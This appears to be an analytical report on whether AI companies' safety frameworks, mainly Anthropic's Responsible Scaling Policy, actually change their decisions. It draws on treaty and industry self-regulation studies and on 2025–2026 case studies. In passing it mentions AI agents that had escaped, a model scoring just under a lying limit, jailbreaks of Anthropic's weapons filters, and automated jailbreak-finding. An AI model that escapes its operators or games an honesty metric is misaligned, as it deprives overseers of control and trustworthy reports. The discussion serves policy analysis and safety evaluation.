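If an explanation is correct, it should also have side effects that a researcher can look for. In the Holmes story, some sheep are lame because the culprit practised on them before trying to injure the horse. If a rule delays launches, we would expect product teams to start leaving time for it in their schedules, even for models that turn out not to need that time.

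Detectives can often find the culprit by eliminating the other suspects, but eliminating rival explanations is a less reliable way to explain a company's decision. Collier's 2019 addendum points out that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. For example, evidence that a company feared a lawsuit does not rule out that its policy also mattered.

### A delayed launch

Suppose a company with a safety framework launches a model a month late. An observer starts with a 30% belief that the framework has real force, meaning that it can delay a launch when safeguards are unfinished. If it does, the observer expects a delay 80% of the time in this situation. If it doesn't, she still expects one 40% of the time, because software is often late. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the framework has force, given the delay, is

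(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 / 0.52, or about 46%.

The delay has raised her confidence that the framework has force from 30% to 46%. But the probability that the framework caused *this* delay is lower, because a company whose framework has force can also have ordinary delays. If ordinary delays happen 40% of the time there too, and the framework never speeds up a launch, the framework accounts for the other 40 percentage points of the 80% chance of a delay. The probability that it caused this delay is then (0.30 × 0.40) / 0.52, or 23%.

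Further evidence can change this probability substantially. A probability of 23% corresponds to odds of 0.3 to 1. Under the factors in the table, a public statement that credits the framework multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability to 31%. The executive's message would raise it to 86%. Searching for the message and not finding it would lower the probability only to 20%. Learning that nobody involved had known about the rule would lower it to about 2%.

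Multiplying these factors is valid only if each piece of evidence is independent of the others. For example, five employees who repeat the official explanation they heard at the same staff meeting count as roughly one witness.

Even if the observer replaced her guesses of 80% and 40% with data on many companies, she could only put limits on the probability of causation, as Dawid and Musio show. If 80% of companies with forceful frameworks delay and 40% of similar companies without them do, then the frameworks caused between 50% and 75% of the first group's delays. The exact share depends on how many launches the frameworks speed up, perhaps by giving staff clearer instructions. That number is unknown because nobody can observe the same launch both with and without a framework. These limits also assume that the two groups are otherwise alike, which selection effects make doubtful.

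### Costly signals

Talk is cheap, so observers often look at what a company has given up. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on them. It applies four kinds to AI:

- Tying hands means making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models.
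- Sunk costs are priced in from the start, such as the cost of building a testing facility.
- Installment costs come due later, such as the cost of continuing verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover some of them depending on how it acts. CSET's examples include investing in models that are easier to interpret.

A signal can reveal what the sender is like or change the sender's incentives, but a commitment has influence only in the second way. A company that has already spent $50 million on a testing facility has shown that it was willing to spend the money. But the money is gone whether or not the company launches a dangerous model, so the spending gives it no new reason to hold back. A public promise does, because the company would be worse off if it broke the promise.

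*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains why such signals can fail. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but much of its argument also applies to companies. One problem is imitation. If the facility earns $200 million worth of trust from customers and regulators, a careless company would build it as readily as a careful one.

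A sender's growing power can also make an old penalty too small. Patell and Guest worry that a country with a decisive advantage would no longer care much about its reputation. Similarly, bad press that could have seriously hurt Anthropic as a start-up in 2023 may matter less to a company worth $1.5 trillion. A company's leaders can also leave or change their minds, so a signal that was accurate when the company sent it may later be misleading.

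Even a genuine sacrifice shows only that something outweighed short-term profit. The company might have feared a lawsuit, wanted to please a government, or had cautious leaders. For instance, Amodei says that Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back, and lost the lead in consumer AI as a result, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That was a real sacrifice, but it fails the simplest hoop test for the influence of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic did not publish until September 2023. If anything, it suggests that the company would sometimes hold back without a written policy. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes a later case, Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview broadly because of its hacking abilities. The policy's influence is doubtful there too, since the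 company had removed references to cyber operations from it two months earlier.

A cost is better evidence that a commitment influenced a company if the company pays it only when it breaks that commitment. Patell and Guest suggest that a country could place assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke a commitment. A company could do the same with, say, $1 billion that it would lose if it launched a model without the safeguards it had promised. If its executives then delayed a launch and discussed the deposit in their messages, an observer would have good reason to think that the commitment had changed their decision.

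## What studies of treaties and industry codes found

Governments choose which treaties to sign and companies choose which industry codes to join, so a good record among members may only reflect who joined. Political scientists and economists have spent decades trying to separate this selection effect from the effect of the promise. They still disagree about some of the answers, even though they have had far more cases to study than anyone who studies AI companies.

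### Compliance and depth

In the early 1990s, several scholars of international law found that governments keep most of their treaties, although few treaties carry serious penalties. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that most breaches result from ambiguous wording, limited resources or changed circumstances. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom objected in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that governments might keep their treaties because the treaties require so little.

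They compared these scholars to a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and in another that has cut none. She hears few mistakes in either and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, although an orchestra that rarely rehearses will probably choose easier music.

Downs and colleagues define the *depth* of an agreement as how far it requires a government to depart from what it would have done otherwise. A treaty that requires a 30% cut in pollution has no depth for a country that was going to cut pollution by 30% anyway, and that country will comply perfectly.

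They suggest estimating depth by comparing the treaty's requirements with either the situation at signing or the trend in the preceding years. The choice of baseline matters a lot for AI companies because their practices change quickly. Suppose a company has 20 security engineers, has been doubling the team every year, and promises to have 75 in two years. That is 55 more than it has today, but five fewer than it would have if the trend continued.

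Deeper agreements also need more enforcement. In a model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% is stable if each side expects two periods of retaliation for cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so retaliation must last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain cuts of more than about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions.

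The historical cases mostly fit. Polluters had already made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and Japan, Italy and the United States all built ships over its limits. When governments agreed on stricter trade rules in the 1990s, they also made it easier to retaliate against violators. But Downs and colleagues chose these cases themselves, and they set aside some deep arms cuts that had no enforcement, attributing them to the collapse of the Soviet Union.

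Anthropic's experience also fits the theory. Its promise to pause was deep, because keeping it could have delayed the company by years, but nobody could penalise the company for dropping it. Anthropic withdrew the promise before it ever applied.

### Whether a monetary treaty constrains or screens

By accepting Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, a country promises not to restrict the everyday payments that people and companies make abroad, such as those for imports. Governments often want to restrict these payments when foreign currency runs short. The IMF does not directly reward countries for accepting the article or punish them for staying out.

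In data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, signatories had restrictions in 26% of yearly observations, compared with 76% for non-signatories. In 2000, the political scientist Beth Simmons controlled for measurable differences between the two groups, such as economic growth, and found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to have restrictions.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data and noticed that much of the change came before the signature. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signing. The IMF encouraged this order of events, because it usually pressed governments to lift their restrictions first and sign afterwards. So the treaty might mainly have screened countries, by admitting those that had already decided to open their economies.

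A government's commitment to open policies is hard to measure, so von Stein tried to correct for it indirectly. Her model has one equation that predicts which countries sign and two that predict restrictions, one for signatories and one for non-signatories. It also estimates whether the unexplained parts of the decisions to sign and to restrict are correlated. Among signatories the correlation was −0.53, which means that unmeasured factors that made countries more likely to sign also tended to make them less likely to restrict payments. After this correction, signing made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in the first year after it lifted its restrictions, and made almost no difference after that. She attributed between 31% and 95% of the original effect to selection.

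Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty that constrains its members should also screen them, because governments that don't intend to keep a promise will avoid making it if breaking it would hurt them. Governments might also have lifted restrictions early because they were planning to sign, in which case the early change is partly an effect of the treaty. Von Stein had considered this and doubted it, partly because countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards.

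Simmons and Hopkins then reran von Stein's model without its correction for selection. The estimate for the year with the largest effect rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points, so selection explained about a quarter of the gap between 13 and 27 points. Most of the rest came from other modelling choices, especially how each model handled the time since a country's last restriction.

They preferred matching, in which researchers pair each signatory with a similar country that did not sign. They had 66 signatories and 1,634 possible comparisons, each covering one country over six years. They matched on past restrictions and on the estimated probability of signing, which was based partly on signs of political will such as membership of the world trade system. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signatories. In the year after signing, the matched signatories were 24.2 percentage points less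 likely to have restrictions than the countries they were paired with (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

Matching cannot remove differences that nobody measured, which was von Stein's original concern. Signing probably had some effect, at least at first, since both sides found one. But even with thirty years of data on more than a hundred countries, the experts could not agree on how large it was.

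### The chemical industry's code

Responsible Care is a closer parallel to AI safety frameworks. The main American chemical trade association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster in India killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. When King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

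King and Lenox could measure results because American plants must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government. They studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they expected from a plant of its size in its part of the industry, and combined the results for each company.

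Companies with unusually high emissions were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for stable differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but this test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis found that members improved faster. Yet the industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a researcher who looked only at members could easily have mistaken a general trend for an effect of the programme.

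Selection worked in opposite directions in these two cases. The IMF treaty attracted countries that were already behaving well, while Responsible Care attracted companies with more to hide or more to fix. An observer who assumes that only the most careful AI companies make promises, and so gives the promises less credit for those companies' good conduct, could be making the wrong correction.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this with instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that makes a company more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome. For example, if regulators put pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey, the company might find it cheaper to join Responsible Care, which would then cover its plant in Louisiana too. Any resulting change in Louisiana should come from membership, unless the company also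 transfers cleaner technology between plants. The paper found no reduction in pollution relative to output at members' plants, and in some versions of the analysis it found a 7–9% increase in toxicity-weighted air pollution. The final version, which used a larger sample, put the average increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at 15.9%.

However, the same two researchers found that membership reduced accidents, by between 0.66 and 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, depending on the method. Explosions destroy a company's equipment and can kill its staff, so the code may have worked best where it helped companies do something they already wanted to do. A code can fail at one purpose and succeed at another, so a single verdict on whether an AI company's framework "works" could hide a similar difference between, say, biological weapons and cyberattacks.

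### Sanctions and outside certification

King and Lenox blamed the disappointing results on the lack of sanctions and suggested that informed outsiders should enforce such codes. The association moved in that direction in 2005, when it began requiring members to get third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, tested the effect of this change by comparing members with non-members before and after the new rule, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found a similar result for accidents at 1,136 facilities.

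Certification could still have a modest effect that these results missed because emissions vary from year to year. But the results are a reason to doubt that audits alone will make AI frameworks effective, since an auditor can confirm that a company follows the required procedures even if those procedures don't reduce the danger.

Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who considers the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents and credits the regulator's presence, which he calls the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The evidence is a case study without a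 comparison group, and the nuclear industry had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry. The institute also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant, which no auditor of an AI framework has today.

### Formal policies and daily work

Organisations can gain approval by adopting a policy while their staff carry on as before. Sociologists call this decoupling, and the idea goes back to a 1977 article by John Meyer and Brian Rowan. King and Lenox cite it to explain how a company could join Responsible Care without making the changes it called for. This can happen without dishonesty, because executives may believe that adopting the policy was the hard part.

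Researchers can detect decoupling by measuring something that should change if the policy is real and that the organisation doesn't manage for public relations. In the chemical industry, that measure was emissions. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, had no such measure and used legal documents instead.

Bebchuk and Tallarita studied an August 2019 pledge in which 181 chief executives of large American companies promised to deliver value to workers, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. They collected more than 600 documents from the 128 public companies whose chief executives had signed, and followed those companies for two years. They reasoned that if the pledge was a real commitment, it should appear in the rules that govern the companies.

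Signing the pledge mostly did not change how the companies were governed. Many updated their governance guidelines during those two years, but they generally added nothing to improve the standing of the other groups, and most kept a commitment to put shareholders first. The companies also continued to tie directors' pay to shareholder value. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the pledge, and all 26 companies opposed them. Most stated explicitly that signing had not required any changes, and none accepted that it had.

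Bebchuk and Tallarita examined governance documents rather than wages or working conditions, so they cannot rule out that these companies already treated their workers well and had nothing to change. Even if that is true, the pledge did not influence how the companies treated their workers.

The same method works on AI companies. A company has a reason to make its commitments sound strong when it publishes a safety framework, and to describe its obligations narrowly when it answers a regulator, a court or an investor. If it tells the public that a rule is binding but tells a court that the rule is only an aspiration, the second statement is better evidence of how the company treats the rule. This evidence can also mislead, because lawyers may understate a policy's role to limit liability.

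### Designs for a dozen companies

The large statistical studies have no direct equivalent for frontier AI, where METR counted only twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025. Suppose five of six companies with strict frameworks delayed a model, compared with two of six with loose ones. If strictness were unrelated to delays, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still occur about 12% of the time. Even if all the strict companies and none of the loose ones delayed a model, the frameworks may not have caused the delays, because cautious companies may be more likely to write strict frameworks. Matching similar companies would shrink the sample further, and selection models like von Stein's need far more data.

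The timing of adoption also makes the frameworks' effects hard to isolate. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all adopted frameworks within about eight months, and most of the others followed around the Seoul deadline. Few comparable companies lack a framework, and anything else that changed in those years, such as better tests or new laws, could be mistaken for an effect of the frameworks. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note the same difficulty in other concentrated industries, where almost every company adopts a code at once.

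AI companies do not have to report near misses or cancelled launches the way chemical plants have to report emissions. King and Lenox studied the chemical industry, one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others.

Comparisons within one company avoid some of these problems, because the founders, staff and competitors stay roughly the same. One option is to compare a company's behaviour before and after it revises a rule. Anthropic extended the interval between its tests from three months to six in October 2024. If its teams immediately began testing half as often, the old rule had been making them test more often than they would have chosen. If they kept testing at the same rate, the old rule probably had not determined how often they tested. Von Stein's finding is a reason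 to check the months before the revision too, since the company may have changed its behaviour first and then updated the text to match.

A second comparison is between risks the framework covers and risks it doesn't. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 but kept biological and cyber risks. Suppose, hypothetically, that the hours its staff spent testing each model for persuasion then fell by 60%, while the hours spent on biological risks fell by 10%. The 10% fall could reflect better tools or a hurried release schedule that affected both areas. The remaining 50 percentage points would estimate the framework's effect on persuasion testing, if testing in the two areas would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

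That assumption is the weak point, because a company chooses what to remove. If OpenAI dropped persuasion because its staff had already lost interest in the risk, testing would have declined anyway, and selection bias would return through the choice of topics instead of companies. Relying on public documents is also a problem, because a company might stop reporting its tests but keep running them.

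The opposite result would be easier to interpret. If a company stays cautious about a risk after dropping it from its framework, as Anthropic did when it held back Claude Mythos Preview, its caution about that risk does not depend on the framework's text.

Commitments with numerical limits can also be tested by checking whether scores cluster just within the limit, as they should if it affects how a company builds its models. A single score, such as the 49% that one xAI model got under the company's 50% limit on lying, could be luck. But if xAI's models were equally likely to score anywhere between 40% and 60% without the limit, the chance of six in a row scoring between 45% and 50% would be 1 in 4,096. A cluster like that would be good evidence that the limit had influenced the scores, though not that the models had become more honest.

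## Decisions that safety commitments are said to have changed

Most of the well-documented cases come from Anthropic, which publishes more about its decisions than its rivals do. In some cases, people at the company say a commitment changed what it did. In others, the company clearly held back, but it is doubtful that any commitment was the reason. The table's last column is a rough rating of the public evidence.

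| Decision | Commitment in force | Main rival explanations | Evidence that it made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic builds strong filters against weapons questions, 2025 | ASL-3 deployment standard | Staff already feared the danger | Moderate, mostly from one insider |
| Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its systems, 2025 | ASL-3 security standard | Any AI company needs better security | Moderate, but the benefit is unclear |
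| Anthropic automates its search for jailbreaks, 2026 | Non-binding Roadmap goal | Better models made it easier | Weak |
| Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | None on cyberattacks | Fear of harm, liability, publicity | Almost none |
| Anthropic delays a training run, November 2026 | A promise to "strongly consider" pausing | Criticism, pending laws, staff transfers | Weak |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra, August 2026 | Rules for Critical models | The Hugging Face break-in | Moderate |
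| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | A disputed rule on misalignment | None needed | Points against influence |

### The filters built for ASL-3

Anthropic's policy required it to make ASL-3 models resistant to persistent attempts to get help with weapons. By the time the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had built Constitutional Classifiers. These are separate AI models that check users' questions and Claude's answers, and block those that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and block.

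Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks as they are without something very much like the RSP. He says researchers chose to work on the classifiers largely because the policy had created pressure to stop jailbreaks. He also says the policy got departments to cooperate on a goal that businesses don't usually prioritise.

That cooperation matters because a classifier that works in a laboratory doesn't protect anything until engineers build it into the systems that serve customers. They also have to keep it fast and cheap, and update those systems whenever researchers improve it. Other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless questions get blocked, and decide who gets an exemption. Partner companies that sell access to Claude have to run the same filters. The people involved report to different managers, have other priorities and disagree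 about what is dangerous. If a few of them neglect the filters, the whole defence is weak.

According to Karnofsky, the policy made it clear to everyone that Anthropic wanted strong filters. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved and took part in decisions that might weaken the defence. The company also wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought its safeguards met the standard. Since then, when someone proposes a new exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often point out that the company would have to explain it in the next update.

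Anthropic would probably have done some of this anyway. In an October 2026 reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei justified the filters by the danger itself, writing that Anthropic had seen concerning results in its uplift trials and had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also strengthened their safeguards in 2025, but they had their own frameworks, so they don't show what a company without one would have done.

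A more useful comparison is between biological weapons, which the RSP made a formal category, and cyberattacks, which it did not. Anthropic introduced its most prominent filters against cyberattacks in June 2026, after one of its models had shown that it could find and exploit flaws in major operating systems. Its filters against biological weapons were running a year earlier, when the company still could not tell whether its models were dangerous. We would expect this pattern if the commitment made Anthropic act sooner. But an engineered epidemic could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, so a cautious company might have started with biology anyway.

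### How much Karnofsky's testimony is worth

Karnofsky was well placed to see what happened, since he began advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after its adoption and joined full-time in January 2025, four months before the company activated ASL-3. He is unsure whether the filters were worth all the effort, and he concedes that the researchers might have done something more valuable with the time.

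However, he helped to invent these policies and led the 2026 rewrite. The new version relies on the idea that public goals can drive work without the threat of a pause, and the filters are his best example of this. He therefore has a reason to credit the policy with the filters, even though he criticizes other parts of it. He also could not observe what Anthropic would have done without the policy.

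Anthropic likewise writes that the RSP was effective in pushing the company to put its ASL-3 protections in place. This adds little evidence, because Karnofsky led the work on the policy and the company may be repeating his view.

Documents from the time would be much better evidence. For example, a research plan from 2024 might show that a team dropped another project to work on classifiers and gave the ASL-3 standard as its reason. Records of exemption requests could show whether the company turned down valuable customers because of the policy. It would also help to know how well the filters worked, since Anthropic overlooked a gap in them for eleven months.

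### Mixed results for security

The ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to put a lot of work into egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, and someone would be more likely to notice.

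Karnofsky thinks the policy caused Anthropic to expand its security capacity faster, concentrate on protecting weights, and put more effort into these controls. He considers the first effect good and the other two mixed. He thinks the controls were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. If he is right, the commitment changed what the company did but may not have made it safer overall.

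Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought that Anthropic had to be able to stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought that the standard did not cover such employees, and he believes that the company probably met this weaker requirement without the bandwidth controls. Anthropic adopted the weaker requirement when it amended the policy eight days before activating ASL-3. The company therefore built the filters its policy called for, but at about the same time relaxed a security requirement that it would have struggled to meet.

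The policy did even less to prepare Anthropic for the levels above ASL-3. Staff understood that these levels would require protecting the company's model weights from governments, and the leadership thought that its models could plausibly reach them within two years. Yet Karnofsky saw none of the urgency that ASL-3 had received. The goals were so daunting that the company could either bet on efforts that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that it would not need the full protections soon. He concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He bases this on a few cases that he worked on himself, but they all involve the same company and much the same policy, so differences between companies cannot explain the contrast.

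### The Roadmap since February 2026

Anthropic has since tried to apply this lesson in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of public goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The company no longer threatens to pause if it misses a goal, so the results are some test of Karnofsky's view that embarrassment is enough. Anthropic keeps an archive of finished and abandoned goals:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
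|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
| Report on how data retention affects safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Finished on 30 September, without physical security controls |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done, retired on 19 October |
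| Find jailbreaks better than bug bounty participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The last goal, and the most impressive, was to develop an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the outsiders Anthropic pays through its bug bounty programme together. When Anthropic set the goal, it was only moderately confident of success. It then built an automated system and tested it on eight forbidden questions against each of three generations of its classifiers. The system beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 cases and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

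Anthropic both set this test and judged the result, but the margin is wide enough that a stricter judge would probably have agreed. Whether the public goal made a difference is much less clear. AI models improved quickly in 2026 and presumably got better at finding jailbreaks, and a company that sells filtered models has its own reasons to want such a tool. The work was also finished almost three months early, so the deadline can hardly have driven it.

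Safety commitments more plausibly influenced the goals that Anthropic finished close to their deadlines. It completed the retention report three days before the target date and the security plan on the date itself. People often finish work just before a deadline because of the deadline, but they can also define "finished" to suit the date. Anthropic reported that it had only "broadly achieved" the substance of the security goal. It had built test environments but had not focused on physical security.

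The company has also changed goals that no longer suited it. In May 2026 it postponed the security plan's deadline by four and a half months so that staff could work on another Roadmap goal. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal for its Constitution, a document about how Claude should behave that is separate from the list behind the classifiers. Anthropic had kept the document public and assessed its models against it, but had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That was a reasonable change, and outsiders know about it only because the company keeps this record.

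Anthropic decided not to set a second goal on data retention. It was already planning a major project on the subject, and it explained that "other internal processes will provide adequate forcing functions." In that case at least, the company believed it would do the work without a public goal. Anthropic also chooses its goals partly because they are achievable, so a high completion rate is little evidence that the goals influence its decisions.

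### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, the day its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect. The company found that the model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. In April it announced that it would not release the model generally. It gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

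The RSP did not require this decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It assesses the four kinds of risk the policy covered and finds the risk of catastrophe low for each. For novel biological weapons, Anthropic believed the risk would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic was instead worried about cyberattacks, which the policy no longer mentioned.

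This denial is strong evidence because Anthropic had good reason to say the opposite. Critics had spent six weeks accusing it of weakening its policy, and it could have answered them by saying the new version had just stopped a dangerous release. The case is therefore a fairly clear example of restraint without a commitment.

Anthropic may have wanted to prevent a wave of attacks, or feared blame and lawsuits if its model caused one. It also got a great deal of publicity. Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thinks its warnings were somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution. The company could have had all of these motives.

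The general release came on 9 June. According to Anthropic, everyone was offered Claude Fable 5, a new model with filters on biology and cybersecurity, while trusted partners were offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant filters lifted. When the filters detected a risky request, a less powerful model usually answered instead. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quotes a product manager who said that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

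Nolan also notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public just over a week earlier. A company preparing to go public would benefit from a new product priced at twice its next best model. The guardrails may still have been the real reason, but they were not perfect. Within days, the US government imposed export controls on both models and Anthropic shut them off. Masnick reports that a jailbreak triggered the controls and that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had alerted the government.

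According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months. Its general release came 105 days, or 15 weeks, after its first internal use. But some of that time would have been needed to test any new model. If Anthropic would normally have taken six weeks, its caution delayed the release by nine weeks.

The RSP could still have had an indirect effect, and may even have shortened the delay. Anthropic released Fable 5 once it had filters it trusted, and its staff had learned to build and run such filters largely through the work on ASL-3. A company without that experience might have had to hold the model back longer, or might have released it with weaker protection.

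### The delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

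Much of the coverage confused this with other decisions. The headline of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, is about a release, although the article describes a delay in training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also led with releases. The confusion is understandable because Amodei disclosed three separate decisions in the same essay. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage on the other two:

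- Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers against misuse.
- It had delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

A company can pause the release of a finished model or delay pretraining a new one. A commitment could have influenced one of these decisions but not the other.

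No written rule seems to have required the training delay. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy was in force, and on 10 November the company had declared that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. That made its promises about competitors relevant. The first promise to delay applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, but Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The second applies only if every close competitor can make a strong case that its risks are contained. OpenAI would have had difficulty making that case two weeks after California sued it over agents that had escaped.

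The remaining possibility is that the clause under which Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" influenced the delay. The timing is consistent with this, since the company announced the delay 20 days after it declared the threshold crossed. If the declaration led executives to discuss a pause that they would not otherwise have discussed, the policy influenced them. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He also said that there had been no security incident or specific concern. Notes from the meeting where the executives decided would show whether anyone raised the clause.

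The case that a written rule triggered the pause on releases is slightly stronger. Anthropic would have broken version 3.4 if it had released the new models with weapons filters weaker than its first ASL-3 classifiers. But Amodei wrote that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that "we believe more capable models require", which seems to be a higher standard that the company chose for itself.

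Anthropic had other reasons to slow down. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement against the company 12 days earlier. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on AI that improves itself. Amodei was also asking Congress for laws to slow AI development, and his proposal would have looked less sincere if Anthropic had not slowed down.

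Nolan reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months. That is a considerable sacrifice, but moving those employees could have delayed the training run by itself.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, which would be a gain of about $105 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation of its share sale. Investors may have thought that a reputation for caution was worth more than six weeks, or that the delay made a disaster or a strict law less likely. They may also have been reacting to rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption. We can't tell which from one morning's share price. But the rise makes it harder to argue that only a firm principle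 could have led Anthropic to accept the delay.

Anthropic's most visible acts of restraint came after it dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, which isn't what you would expect if firmer promises produced more restraint. When the company dropped the promise, thezvi complained that it now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all around decisions about model releases". Its models became much more dangerous during the same months, which is enough to explain the later restraint, so the timing doesn't show that dropping the promise made Anthropic more careful.

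An earlier delay might be a better example of the policy at work. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports that a bioweapons scare during a test delayed the release of a Claude model. Anthropic's policy has called for tests of this kind since 2023. If the company held the model back because of a result from such a test, the policy gave it both the warning and a reason to wait. Internal messages from that time could show whether staff discussed the policy or were simply alarmed.

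Anthropic's next delays may be easier to assess. Amodei also announced an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research to improve later models. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it waited 14 days and compare the delay with how soon it began using earlier models. The company will still decide which models advance the frontier, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested for a law.

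### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode, listed nine things that he thought contradicted Anthropic's principles. Four concerned its drive to build more powerful AI: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks. Two more were the rewritten RSP and the weaker compliance framework.

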